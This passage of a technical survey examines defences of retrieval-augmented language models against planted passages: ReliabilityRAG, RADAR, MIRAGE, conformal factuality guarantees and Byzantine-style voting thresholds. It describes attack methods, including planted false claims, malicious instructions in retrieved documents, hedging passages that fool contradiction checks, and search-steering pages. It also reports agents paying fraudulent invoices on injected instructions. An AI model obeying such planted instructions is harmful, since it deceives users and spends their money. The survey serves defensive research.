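Shen and colleagues assume that malicious passages will contradict the honest ones, because an attacker who wants a specific output has to diverge from them. But a passage can diverge by adding a false claim that contradicts nothing in the honest passages. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail and that a sophisticated attacker could design an attack around it. *PURPOSE* (2026) describes attacks of this general kind, in which a planted document accepts the established facts and adds a false later event.

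A system could exclude the false closure by requiring at least three passages to entail each statement. If the attacker controls at most two passages, at least one of the three must be honest. But this rule would also remove true details that only one or two passages mention.

### Test results

Shen and colleagues tested the method with three small language models, all now old. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one of them replaced by an instruction to output a chosen wrong answer. The news column gives the percentage of 100 RealtimeQA questions that the model answered correctly. The biography column gives the average score, out of 100, that GPT-4o gave to 50 biographies.

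| System and position of the planted passage | News questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 77 | 81 |
| No defence, planted first | 49 | 66 |
| No defence, planted tenth | 64 | 10 |
| RobustRAG, no attack | 71 | 61 |
| RobustRAG, planted first | 68 | 60 |
| RobustRAG, planted tenth | 70 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG, no attack | 76 | 80 |
| ReliabilityRAG, planted first | 70 | 78 |
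| ReliabilityRAG, planted tenth | 76 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG's advantage is clearest on biographies. It gives the model whole passages, while the keyword version of RobustRAG has to write biographies from a short list of words. On the news questions, the two methods differ by only two to six points. Planting false text instead of an instruction gave similar results.

In another test, Shen and colleagues replaced passages that lacked the correct answer with reworded versions of passages that contained it. They then planted four of the ten passages, twice the share that Theorem 1 allows. With Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the news questions correctly, compared with about 26% for RobustRAG.

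One result suggests that some of this robustness comes from parts of the method other than the contradiction checks, perhaps from discarding irrelevant passages or from showing the model fewer passages at once. Shen and colleagues reversed each NLI verdict with a probability of one half, which made the verdicts no more informative than coin tosses. Mistral-7B still answered 51 to 55% of the news questions correctly under attack. With no defence, it answered 49% correctly when the planted passage came first and 12% when it came last.

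### Sampling from fifty passages

Checking every subset of fifty passages is impossible, so Shen and colleagues offer a version that samples 20 pairs of passages, choosing higher-ranked passages more often. The model writes an answer from each pair. The contradiction check then runs on these 20 answers, and the final answer comes from the largest consistent group.

Let η be the probability that a single draw picks a planted passage. A pair contains no planted passage with probability (1 − η)². For η = 0.1, this is 81%, and a standard inequality shows that at least half of the 20 pairs are free of planted passages with a probability of at least

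1 − e^(−2 × 20 × (0.81 − 0.5)²) ≈ 97.9%

Shen and colleagues present this as the probability of a robust answer. That assumes the contradiction check works whenever fewer than half of the pairs contain a planted passage, as in the proof for a checker without errors. Theorem 1 allows planted passages in only one-fifth of the pairs. With that limit, the same inequality gives a guarantee of less than 1%, because the expected share of clean pairs, 81%, is barely above the required 80%. An exact calculation gives about a 67% chance that at least 16 of the 20 pairs are clean, and possible errors in the contradiction check would reduce the guarantee further.

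This version depends heavily on the ranking. In the tests, each passage had 90% of the weight of the one above it, so the top passage had about 10% of the total weight. An attacker who controls the bottom 25 passages has only about 7% of the weight, and most pairs are still clean. An attacker who controls the top four has about 35%, and on average fewer than half of the pairs are clean.

The tests with Mistral-7B show the same pattern. A planted passage reached the final set for 0.8% of the news questions when it was in last place and 61% when it was in first place. The 61% rate is far higher than one might expect from the 97.9% figure for a passage with 10% of the weight. Shen and colleagues explain that the system first discards many irrelevant passages, which gives the top passage a larger share of the remaining weight.

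They also tested an attack aimed at the contradiction check, in which the planted passage hedges between the correct answer and a false one. With this attack, a top-ranked planted passage reached the final set for 72% of questions, up from 61%. Accuracy did not fall, because the model often chose the single answer that the honest passages gave. A stronger attack might use a page that seems harmless alone but misleads the model when read with other pages. The theorem implicitly assumes that a page has the same content whether it is read alone or with others, and Shen and colleagues leave open how to handle this kind of attack.

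### RADAR: an exact solution to a different problem

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, presented a successor at the ICML conference. ReliabilityRAG uses only contradictions and treats each as a yes or no. RADAR uses the NLI model's probabilities for both entailment and contradiction, and gives each passage three kinds of score:

- **Sᵢ, the benefit of keeping passage i.** This is high if its answer agrees with other well-supported answers and the passage ranks highly.
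- **Fᵢ, the benefit of removing it.** This is high if its answer contradicts well-supported ones.
- **Mᵢⱼ, the agreement between passages i and j.** The system pays this amount if it keeps one and removes the other.

Let yᵢ be 1 if the system keeps passage i and 0 if it removes it. RADAR chooses the labels that minimise

E(y) = Σᵢ [yᵢFᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)Sᵢ] + Σᵢ<ⱼ Mᵢⱼ|yᵢ − yⱼ|

Because no Mᵢⱼ is negative, this is equivalent to the minimum-cut problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. Well-known algorithms solve it exactly and quickly, even for large numbers of passages. Chen and colleagues prove this equivalence, but they don't prove that the best labels exclude planted passages.

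RADAR would fail on the obscure footbridge, which has one useful honest passage and two planted ones that agree on 1952. The planted answers support each other, so they have high values of Sᵢ, and the honest answer contradicts them, so it has a high Fᵢ. The optimal solution keeps the planted passages and removes the honest one, so RADAR would solve its optimisation problem perfectly and still pass on the wrong year. Because it compares only the answers drawn from the pages, it would also keep pages that agree on 1932 but add a false closure.

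#### Remembering the previous answer

RADAR is also designed for questions that users ask repeatedly while the web changes. It adds its previous answer to the graph as if it were another passage. If π is the earlier belief that this answer is correct and L is its average support among the new passages, the updated belief is

πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L))

For example, if π is 0.8 and the average support falls to 0.3, the belief falls only to 0.63. Suddenly adding many planted pages therefore has less effect. But the formula also slows the fall of belief in a false answer, so an attacker who succeeds once may benefit from the memory later. Chen and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that an incorrect answer would get little support from *valid* new documents, but planted documents are not valid.

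In tests with a DeepSeek model and ten passages, RADAR and ReliabilityRAG were almost equally accurate. With a malicious instruction in the first passage, both answered 69% of the news questions correctly, and the attack succeeded on 11% with RADAR and 15% with ReliabilityRAG. On Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG was slightly more accurate under the same attack (65% versus 63%), but the attack succeeded about twice as often as it did with RADAR.

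RADAR's advantage was larger on 500 questions whose answers change over time. When the first of fifty passages contained the attacker's instruction, RADAR answered 64% of the questions correctly, compared with 54% for a version of ReliabilityRAG that kept all the earlier documents. The attack succeeded on 18% of questions with RADAR and 43% with ReliabilityRAG. In a separate test with fifty passages, RADAR took 87 seconds per question, about twice as long as ReliabilityRAG, because it answers from every passage separately.

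### MIRAGE: checking sentences and falling back on memory

*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng et al., 2026) applies the NLI model to sentences from the passages instead of to answers. It treats each sentence as a claim and compares claims that come from different sources and share enough words. It also runs extra searches for evidence against the leading claims. Each claim gets a score based on how many other claims support it, the quality of its website and its retrieval score.

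MIRAGE then looks for the set of claims with the highest total score, where support between claims adds points and contradictions subtract them. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so MIRAGE starts with all the claims and removes one at a time as long as the total improves. This search can stop before reaching the best set, so MIRAGE lacks even RADAR's guarantee of an exact solution. Eletter and colleagues also prove no theorem about robustness.

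Finally, MIRAGE uses the remaining claims only if contradictions are rare enough and the claims come from enough different websites. Otherwise, it discards the retrieved text and prompts the model to answer from memory.

MIRAGE reads whole sentences, so it at least examines the false closure date as a claim. But if nothing supports or contradicts the claim, its retrieval score still gives it a positive score overall, unless its website's quality counts against it. MIRAGE then keeps the claim because removing it would lower the total. Only the extra search might help, by finding a page that says the bridge is open.

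Eletter and colleagues tested MIRAGE on questions that need long answers, with 20 passages each. A language model had made small factual changes to none, half or all of the passages. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's average factuality scores, out of 100, and how often MIRAGE used the retrieved text. Without retrieval, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.

| Altered passages | No defence | MIRAGE | Retrieved text used |
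|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85 | 88 | 87% |
| half | 54 | 83 | 49% |
| all | 40 | 78 | 0% |

When every passage was altered, MIRAGE always fell back on the model's memory, so its score doesn't measure how well it finds truth in the passages. It did well because the model already knew most of the answers. The result for half-altered passages is more informative because MIRAGE used the retrieved text for about half of the questions.

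These tests also favoured a method that looks for contradictions, because the language model altered each passage separately and nothing made the errors agree. MIRAGE assumes that correct claims recur across sources while false ones contradict each other. An attacker who publishes the same false date on several websites would produce agreement, and could meet both conditions for using the retrieved text. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated misinformation may appear trustworthy. When they removed the requirement for different websites, the score with all passages altered fell from 78 to 57, so much of the protection depends on how hard it is for an attacker to control several sites.

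The NLI model is another weak point. It agreed with human judgements on 91% of 150 pairs of claims, but it labelled as supported about 29% of the pairs that people judged unsupported, even though nobody had written those pairs to fool it.

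## Statistical guarantees and what an attacker does to them

The guarantees for RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG assume a limit on how many passages an attacker can plant for one question. Conformal prediction uses past mistakes to ensure that at most a chosen share α of new answers contain a false claim. It doesn't require a bound on the entailment checker's errors, but it does require the old and new questions to be exchangeable, which an attacker can prevent.

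### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied the technique to text written by a language model. Their method, conformal factuality, prepares the threshold as follows:

1. **Collect calibration questions.** Each comes with a reference that the designer trusts, such as a known answer.
2. **Draft and split.** The language model answers each question, and the system splits the answer into claims.
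3. **Score the claims.** A higher score should mean that a claim is more likely to be true. One option is to generate five more answers to the same question and count how many support the claim.
4. **Label the claims.** A person or a program decides whether the reference entails each one.
5. **Find the worst mistake.** For each question, let V be the highest score of any claim that the reference does not entail. If it entails them all, V is minus infinity.
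6. **Set the threshold.** Sort the n values of V from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

A new question has no reference. The system drafts an answer, splits it into claims, scores each one, and merges only those that score above the threshold.

Suppose one calibration answer is about a bridge and makes four claims.

| Claim | Score | Does the reference entail it? |
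|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932. | 0.9 | yes |
| It carries two railway tracks. | 0.8 | yes |
| A local engineer designed it. | 0.6 | no |
| It replaced a wooden bridge. | 0.3 | no |

Here V = 0.6, because a threshold of 0.6 is just high enough to remove both bad claims. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest value of V. The guarantee is

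Pr[the reference entails everything in the filtered answer] ≥ 1 − α

#### The proof

The new question also has a value V, although nobody can compute it without a reference. With the 99 calibration values, that makes 100. If the 100 questions are exchangeable and no two values are equal, the new value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is no higher than the 90th calibration value is 90 in 100. When that happens, all false claims in the new answer score at or below the threshold, and the filter removes them.

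The proof uses exchangeability only to show that every rank is equally likely. Mohri and Hashimoto break ties with a little random noise. The proof assumes nothing about the language model or the quality of the scores. Random scores would give the same guarantee, but the filter would then delete many more true claims.

The number of calibration questions limits how small α can be. With 99 questions, the strictest target is 1%, which sets the threshold at the highest value of V. A stricter target would require the system to delete everything.

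Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers by GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three collections. The filter raised the share of short biographies free of bad claims from about 30% to about 80% by removing about half of the claims. On questions from Google users, it raised the share of correct answers from 78% to 93% by removing about a quarter of the claims.

#### An average over questions

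The guarantee allows the error rate to differ widely between subjects. For example, suppose eight-ninths of the questions are about famous bridges, where 95% of the filtered answers are correct, and the rest are about obscure ones, where only half are. Overall, 90% of the filtered answers are correct, which is the guaranteed rate.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a designer normally draws one set and keeps the resulting threshold. With 99 independent calibration questions and α = 0.1, the long-run share of correct answers varies around 90% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

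### Truth as the labels define it

Conformal factuality checks entailment during calibration, comparing each claim with a trusted reference rather than the retrieved passages. If a planted page gives a bridge's opening year as 1952 and the reference gives 1932, the claim "The bridge opened in 1952" counts as false, even though a retrieved passage entails it. The guarantee is therefore about truth, provided the references and labels are correct.

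This doesn't contradict the two-worlds proof, because calibration uses information that isn't in the passages, namely how often past claims with a given score were true. An attacker who can write anything makes that record irrelevant.

Mohri and Hashimoto allow the reference to be as broad as the Wikipedia pages on a subject, or everything Google can find. An attacker who could edit those pages before calibration could also influence the labels.

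### The bound when some queries are attacked

Suppose that after calibration an attacker plants passages that affect a share q of all queries. For each query, compare the answer that the system gives with the one it would have given without the attack. Without it, at most a share α of answers would contain a false claim. The attack changes answers only to the affected queries, so even if every one of those becomes false,

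Pr[the filtered answer contains a false claim] ≤ α + q

With α = 10% and q = 5%, the error rate is at most 15%. If the attacker picks queries at random, the error rate is at most 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%, because the system would have answered some of the attacked queries wrongly anyway. An attacker who picks only queries that the system would have answered correctly can reach 15%.

This bound holds whatever the attacker writes, even if they know the threshold and the scoring method. It assumes that the calibration set is clean and that the queries would be exchangeable with it if there were no attack.

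The bound guarantees nothing for a query that the attacker has picked. Suppose 20 out of a million queries are about the bridge. An attacker who corrupts all 20 has q = 0.002%, so the bound rises only from 10% to 10.002%, but everyone who asks about the bridge may be told 1952. A certificate that holds for every attack within a budget would protect each certified query separately.

A value for q is also hard to justify, because q counts queries, not pages. If 5% of users ask about an election in the same week, one planted page that ranks highly for those questions could make q = 5%.

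### Scores based on retrieved passages

Conformal-RAG, a method from 2025, adapts conformal factuality to retrieval by using the passages to score claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give its score as

R(c) = max(0, max over d of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d))

where x is the question, c the claim and d a retrieved passage, and sim measures how similar two embeddings are. A claim scores highly if at least one passage resembles both the question and the claim.

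A single planted passage can give a false claim a high score. "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1952" closely resembles both the question about the opening year and the claim that it was 1952. A genuine passage that gives 1932 may also raise the false claim's score, because its embedding is probably similar too. Calibration compensates for a weak score by raising the threshold, but only for mistakes that occurred in the calibration set.

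#### How much of the answer survives

Rehman and Yeh applied this score to multi-hop retrieval, where a language model rewrites the search query after seeing the first results. They tested two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on 60 questions from each of three collections. They split each set of 60 into 30 calibration and 30 test questions in 100 ways. At a target of 95%, 95.8% to 97.2% of filtered answers contained no unsupported claim, compared with 56% to 76% of unfiltered answers.

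However, an empty answer contains no false claim, so it counts as a success. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, 96.4% of answers met the standard, but only 9.7% kept any claims, and only 72% of those were fully supported. The filtering is this severe partly because the calibration set is small. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the threshold is the highest of the 30 values of V, so one false claim with a very high score can leave most later answers empty.

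A newer model still lost many answers. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) let a model decide whether to search again, with a limit of three searches. The table shows GPT-6 Luna's results with a 95% target.

| Questions | Fully supported without the filter | Non-empty after the filter | Fully supported among non-empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81% | 36% | 95% |
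| Natural Questions | 65% | 17% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 51% | 96% |

Letting the model choose its searches also changes the score, because a passage found through a follow-up query is scored by its similarity to that query rather than to the user's question. An attacker could exploit this with two pages, one that prompts the model to search for a particular phrase and another that matches the phrase almost exactly.

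The labels in these experiments are weaker than those of Mohri and Hashimoto, who checked claims by hand. In both studies, Rehman and Yeh used the same model to write the answers and to label the claims. In the multi-hop study, the labelling model received the retrieved evidence as well as the reference answer. If the reference answer is only "1932", the model has to label a claim about the number of tracks from the evidence or from its own memory. For such details, the guarantee is more about whether the evidence supports the claim than whether the claim is true.

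The ranking argument can also guarantee that a system keeps enough content. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses it to set a threshold so that, with probability at least 1 − α, a summary retains a chosen share of a document's important sentences. A similar threshold for retaining true claims would give a form of completeness. But that threshold might be lower than the one needed to remove false claims, in which case no single threshold would provide both guarantees.

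#### Counting errors only among the answers given

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, avoid giving credit for silence. Their system either returns a whole answer or says "I don't know", and their theorem bounds the error rate among the answers it returns:

Pr[the answer does not entail the reference | the system answers] ≤ U

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data, which must be independent samples from the same distribution as the new questions. The designer chooses a target value of U, and if the method can't guarantee it, it returns the lowest value it can. To save human effort, people label only some of the calibration answers and an NLI model labels the rest. The theorem accounts for the model's estimated error rate.

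Entailment here runs in the opposite direction from conformal factuality. Suppose the reference says that the bridge opened in 1932.

| Generated answer | Reference entails the answer (Mohri and Hashimoto) | Answer entails the reference (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in the twentieth century. | correct | incorrect |
| It opened in 1932 and closed in 2019. | incorrect | correct |

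Lee and colleagues would therefore not count the false closure in the second answer as an error. They asked for an error rate of at most 25% with 98% confidence. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 73% of the questions and was wrong on 16% of those, while the much weaker Alpaca-7B answered 32% and was wrong on 7% of those. Neither model retrieved any documents.

An attack can do more damage to an error rate measured only over answered queries. If the system answers a share *a* of all queries and the attacker affects a share *q*, the error rate among its answers can rise by as much as *q/a*. For a system that answers 32% of queries, an attack on 5% of queries can raise a guaranteed limit of 25% by about 16 percentage points, to 41%. A more cautious system gives fewer answers, so the same number of attacked queries can make up a larger share of them.

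### Breaking exchangeability in tests

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind RADAR, tests what happens to conformal factuality when its main assumption fails. It assumes perfect retrieval, so every question comes with reference text sufficient to answer it. The questions ask for biographies, solutions to mathematics problems and answers to search queries. Some scores come from NLI models and some from language models rating their own confidence in each claim.

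In the first test, GPT-4 wrote the calibration answers and Qwen3-4B wrote the test answers. The share of filtered answers without a false claim could then fall below the target, especially at high targets and on the mathematics problems. Filtering with some NLI scores still met the target, but only by deleting many true claims, and it did not meet the target consistently when other models wrote the answers.

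In the second test, which is closer to an attack, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote the false claims, and the researchers kept only those the model judged it might have produced itself. As the share of replaced claims rose, factuality fell sharply below the target. The α + q bound gives no protection here, because replacing even one claim in ten can affect almost every answer, which makes q close to 1.

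These false claims were in the answers and the reference text was clean, so a scorer could in principle have caught them by comparing the two. A false claim backed by a planted passage would be harder to catch because the scorer would then have text that supports it.

Chen and colleagues then added false claims to the calibration answers too. When false replacements made up 25% of the claims in both the calibration and test sets, the filter met its target again but left far more answers empty. With only 10% in the calibration set and 25% in the test set, factuality stayed well below the target. Calibrating on attacked examples therefore works if the designer anticipates the attack, but an attacker who learns what the designer expected can use a different attack.

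#### A retriever that misses the right passage

Exchangeability can also fail without an attacker, because of how the retriever works. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) used conformal prediction to filter passages instead of claims. It set a retrieval-score threshold that 90% of passages known to come from the right document passed. If every question had at least one passage from the right document among the ten retrieved, about 90% of questions should have had a passage above the threshold.

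On most of the 13 datasets, the result was close to or above 90%, but on two collections of financial questions it was only 75.8% and 61.4%. The retriever, which matches keywords, often failed to find the right passage for these questions. The threshold was based only on right passages that the retriever had found, so it did not represent questions for which the retriever found none. On these two collections, filtering also reduced the share of answers consistent with the reference, from 60% to 50% and from 65% to 50%. Adding a second model to reorder the retrieved passages caused the opposite problem on Natural Questions, where more questions than expected had a passage above the threshold.

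Geissler and colleagues suggest using this percentage to check whether a retriever suits a dataset. It would be poor at detecting attacks because it counts any passage that scores above the threshold. A planted passage that displaced the right one and scored highly would make the retriever look better.

### Guarantees that allow for some change

Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, prove a bound that still holds when new cases differ from the calibration cases by a limited amount. They measure the difference by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let R̂ be the average loss on the calibration set, s its standard deviation, and ρ the largest distance allowed. Apart from terms for sampling error, the average loss on new cases is at most

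R̂ + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R̂) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) × s

If each answer is either right or wrong and 10% are wrong during calibration, then s = 0.3. For ρ = 0.2, the bound is about 33%, a large increase for a modest distance. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the bounds stopped being informative beyond about ρ = 0.2.

The loss in those tests was based on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order. "The bridge opened in 1952" shares four of its five words with "The bridge opened in 1932", so its loss would be only 0.2. A low average ROUGE-L loss therefore does not mean that few answers are false.

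C-RAG's theorem also doesn't cover the attacker in the bridge example. It lets the questions and reference answers change while the system stays the same, so it could cover someone who floods the system with unusual questions. But planting a page changes the document collection, which is part of the system. To cover this attack, the theorem would have to treat the retrieved passages as part of each case and limit the distance between these larger cases. Kang and colleagues created their shifts by reweighting existing test questions, without adding any documents.

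Extending the theorem this way would still give a looser bound than counting attacked queries. Suppose the attacker chooses 4% of queries and makes them unlike anything in the calibration set. The Hellinger distance is then √0.04 = 0.2, which gives a bound of 33%, while α + q gives 14%. The second bound is lower because it uses the fact that the other 96% of queries are unchanged.

#### Choosing a stricter threshold

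A designer who can limit the share of queries that are attacked can allow for them in advance. To keep the total error rate at 10% when 5% of queries may be attacked, the designer has to set the filter's target error rate to α = 5%.

A similar correction works for attacks on the calibration set. If an attacker changes three of the 99 values of V, the new value at any given rank is still at least as high as the original value three ranks below. Taking the 93rd value instead of the 90th therefore gives a threshold at least as high as the clean data would have given.

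| What the attacker may do | Value to use as the threshold, out of 99 |
|---|---|
| nothing | 90th |
| corrupt 3 calibration cases | 93rd |
| attack 5% of new queries | 95th |
| both | 98th |

A higher target requires deleting more text. When Rehman and Yeh raised the target from 90% to 95% for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, the share of non-empty answers fell from 51% to 17%.

These corrections still give a guarantee only on average across queries. To protect each attacked query as well as any other, the designer could raise the threshold by the largest amount an attacker can add to a claim's score. With Conformal-RAG's score, that amount is nearly the whole range, because one planted passage can raise a claim's score from close to 0 to close to 1. Scoring each claim by its third-best passage instead of its best would help if the attacker controls at most two passages, because a high score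 would then require support from at least one honest passage. But that honest passage might be the one that gives 1932 and merely resembles the claim about 1952.

The attacker also changes which claims the language model writes. Calibration on clean passages measures how the model's ordinary mistakes score, and those mistakes may never include an attacker's claim such as "The bridge opened in 1952." Kang and colleagues, Rehman and Yeh, Chen and colleagues, and Geissler and colleagues all tested without planted passages, so their results don't show how such claims would score.

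## Joining the partial guarantees into one theorem

Each guarantee so far covers only part of the path from a question to an accepted answer. Even with a certified checker, the passages may be false, and a limit on planted passages doesn't prevent the checker's mistakes. The simplest way to combine the guarantees is to add up the probabilities of each possible failure.

### Adding up the errors

Suppose the system splits an answer into claims and finds a passage that appears to entail each one. If it accepts a false answer, at least one of these events has happened:

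- **Misread claim (M):** the claims together do not entail the answer.
- **Wrong entailment (E):** the checker accepted a claim that its passage does not entail.
- **False premise (F):** a passage that the checker relied on is false.

If none of them has happened, the passages are true, so the claims are true, and so is the answer. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which gives

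Pr[the system accepts a false answer] ≤ Pr[M] + Pr[E] + Pr[F]

The bound doesn't require the errors to be independent. But all three probabilities must hold for the same questions and attackers, so we can't use figures from unrelated tests. For example, Acar and Goldweber's count of unsafe translations comes from statements about cloud security, with no attacker involved.

Long answers weaken the guarantee quickly. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported and passing the checker anyway.

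| Claims in the answer | Limit on Pr[E] | Pr[E] if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 8 | 8% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 20% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% |

If each of eight claims also has a 1% chance of misstating its part of the answer, the total reaches 16% before we count false passages. Keeping Pr[E] at 1% for eight claims would require a checker error of 0.125% per claim.

A system that rejects the whole answer when one claim fails can do better. An unsupported answer contains at least one unsupported claim, and the system accepts the answer only if that claim passes. If the checker passes each unsupported claim with probability at most 1%, whatever the rest of the answer contains, the system accepts an unsupported answer with probability at most 1%, regardless of its length. This requires a worst-case bound on the checker, and no one has such a bound for a language model.

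The attacker has the most influence over the false premise. For a question the attacker has chosen, Pr[F] can be close to 100%, and the sum then guarantees nothing. Some soundness theorems assume that this problem does not arise. *PAGR* (2026) proves a "retrieval soundness" result for a system that attaches a proof to each retrieved fact, assuming that the sources are correct and the rules of inference are sound. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, prove a similar conditional result for what an AI agent may assert about itself and its user.

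### Requiring k′ + 1 passages

The earlier remedy for the false closure date, requiring three passages to entail each statement, extends to any budget: accept a claim only if at least k′ + 1 retrieved passages each entail it separately. The rule needs three assumptions:

1. The attacker controls at most k′ of the retrieved passages.
2. The checker accepts a claim from an honest passage only if the passage entails it.
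3. Honest passages are true.

Suppose k′ + 1 passages pass the check for a claim. The attacker controls at most k′ of them, so at least one is honest. That passage entails the claim and is true, so the claim is true. If every claim in an answer passes and the claims together entail the answer, the answer is true.

This elementary argument removes much of the earlier difficulty. The system doesn't need to identify which passage is honest, and the argument holds even if the attacker knows the rule. The checker can also make any number of mistakes about *planted* passages, because the rule already allows for all k′ of them to count in favour of a false claim.

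In the bridge example, k′ is 2, so a claim needs three passages. The fourth row of the table uses the version in which both planted passages falsely say that the bridge closed in 2019.

| Claim | Passages that entail it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932. | 6 honest | accepted |
| It opened in 1952. | 2 planted | refused |
| It opened in 1923. | 1 honest but mistaken | refused |
| It closed to traffic in 2019. | 2 planted | refused |
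| It carries two railway tracks (true). | 1 honest | refused |

The false closure date got past the contradiction checks because no honest passage mentioned it. It fails under this rule for the same reason, since a passage that doesn't mention the date can't support it. The last row shows the rule's drawback. The rule can't distinguish a true detail found on only one honest page from a false detail found on only one planted page, so it must refuse both.

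The rule also rejects any claim that follows only from two paragraphs read together. One remedy is to require k′ + 1 groups of passages that each entail the claim, with no passage in more than one group. The proof still works because each planted passage can corrupt only one group, but a claim that needs two paragraphs would require six suitable passages when k′ is 2.

Nor does the rule stop misleading truths such as "The bridge opened in 1932 or 1952", which passes with eight passages.

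### The same rule in fault-tolerant computing

Computer scientists have long used this argument for networks in which some machines are "Byzantine", meaning that they may behave in any way, including maliciously. *Broadcast Using Certified Propagation Algorithm in Presence of Byzantine Faults* (Tseng, Vaidya and Bhandari, 2012) analyses an algorithm in which a machine that can't hear the original sender accepts a message once f + 1 distinct neighbours have repeated it. Here f is the largest number of faulty neighbours that any honest machine can have.

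The proof extends along a chain of machines because each honest machine applies the same test before repeating a message. Honest websites don't apply this test before repeating a claim, so a planted date can spread to honest pages.

Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2026), in *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults*, prove that the threshold can't be lower. If t monitors may lie, an outside client needs t + 1 matching reports, because t matching reports could all be lies. The paper also shows that honest monitors can be sure of recovering a true event only if at least 2t + 1 monitors witnessed it, since t of those witnesses may be faulty and keep silent.

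The same arithmetic applies to passages. An attacker who can displace or rewrite k′ passages may remove k′ that support a true claim. To guarantee that the claim still passes, at least 2k′ + 1 passages in the original list must entail it, or five when k′ is 2. A list of ten passages cannot provide this guarantee for any claim when k′ is 5 or more.

Malkhi and Reiter, in *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, replace the single number with a list of the sets of servers that might fail together, such as all the servers under one administrator. A client accepts a value only if the servers that returned it could not all be faulty. For retrieved text, one such set might contain every page on one host. This lets a client treat ten pages on one host differently from ten pages on ten hosts.

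### A version for AI agents

The closest published counterpart for language models is *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026). It describes a system that decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action such as paying an invoice. The system reads each source in isolation and counts the separate parties, called control domains, that an attacker would have to take over.

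An action is *feasible* if corrupting at most k domains could explain all the evidence against it. The main theorem is that a system which must never take a wrong action may act only when exactly one action is feasible. The proof reuses the two-worlds argument, with two feasible actions in place of the two opening years. The theorem also shows that no other safe rule abstains less often.

Pandey and colleagues' rule can accept claims that the k′ + 1 rule does not. Suppose at most two of four independent sources are corrupt, and two give a bridge's opening year as 1932, one as 1952 and one as 1923. The k′ + 1 rule accepts no year, because it needs three sources that agree. Pandey and colleagues' rule accepts 1932, because if any other year were correct, at least three sources would be corrupt.

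But that reasoning assumes every honest source gives the right value. In the original bridge example, one honest misprint is enough to make the rule abstain. Three passages contradict 1932 and the budget is only two, so no year is feasible.

Pandey and colleagues tested five models on simulated payments. Each model faced 80 cases, and in 54 of them one of five documents contained a malicious instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted it, but agents using the other four models made the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of the attacked cases. With the certifier, no agent made a fraudulent payment, and the certifier wrongly abstained in at most 4% of cases without an attack. With only 54 attacks per model, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5.6%.

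### If the budget is wrong

Nobody can observe k′ directly, so one option is to add the probability that the attacker exceeds the budget to the sum of errors. If each of ten passages independently had a 5% chance of coming from the attacker, the attacker would control three or more for about 1.2% of questions. But independence is a poor assumption, because someone who wants to change the answer about one bridge will plant several pages about that bridge.

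Tseng and colleagues also describe a version of their algorithm that works when f is unknown. Each machine tries every possible value of f in parallel and keeps the message that passes at the highest value. When passages give competing answers, this amounts to accepting the answer with the most support, which is 1932 in the bridge example.

The proof replaces knowledge of f with the assumption that the network can tolerate the actual number of faults. For passages, this means more than k′ of them must support the true answer. The obscure footbridge, with one useful honest passage and two planted ones, doesn't meet this condition, and the method would accept 1952.

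Conflicting results can at least show that an assumption is false. If 1932 and 1952 each had at least three supporting passages, at least one of the rule's three assumptions would be false, and the system could abstain.

### When honest pages err or copy

The bridge example already violates the assumption that honest passages are true, because one of them misprints the year as 1923. If both planted passages repeated that misprint, three passages would support the false year, and it would pass.

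The remedy is a higher threshold. If at most h honest passages share any one false claim, the system should require k′ + h + 1 supporting passages. With h = 1, a claim needs four passages, so 1923 fails and 1932, which has six, still passes. Choosing h is hard because honest errors tend to spread. *Attacks by Content* (2025) notes that misleading claims often repeat and that misinforming documents from different sources often cluster together.

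Pandey and colleagues have a precise way to discount copies when their origins are known. For each passage, they list every party whose corruption would be enough to corrupt it. They then find the smallest group that includes at least one party from every list. This group is called a minimum hitting set, and its size m replaces the number of passages.

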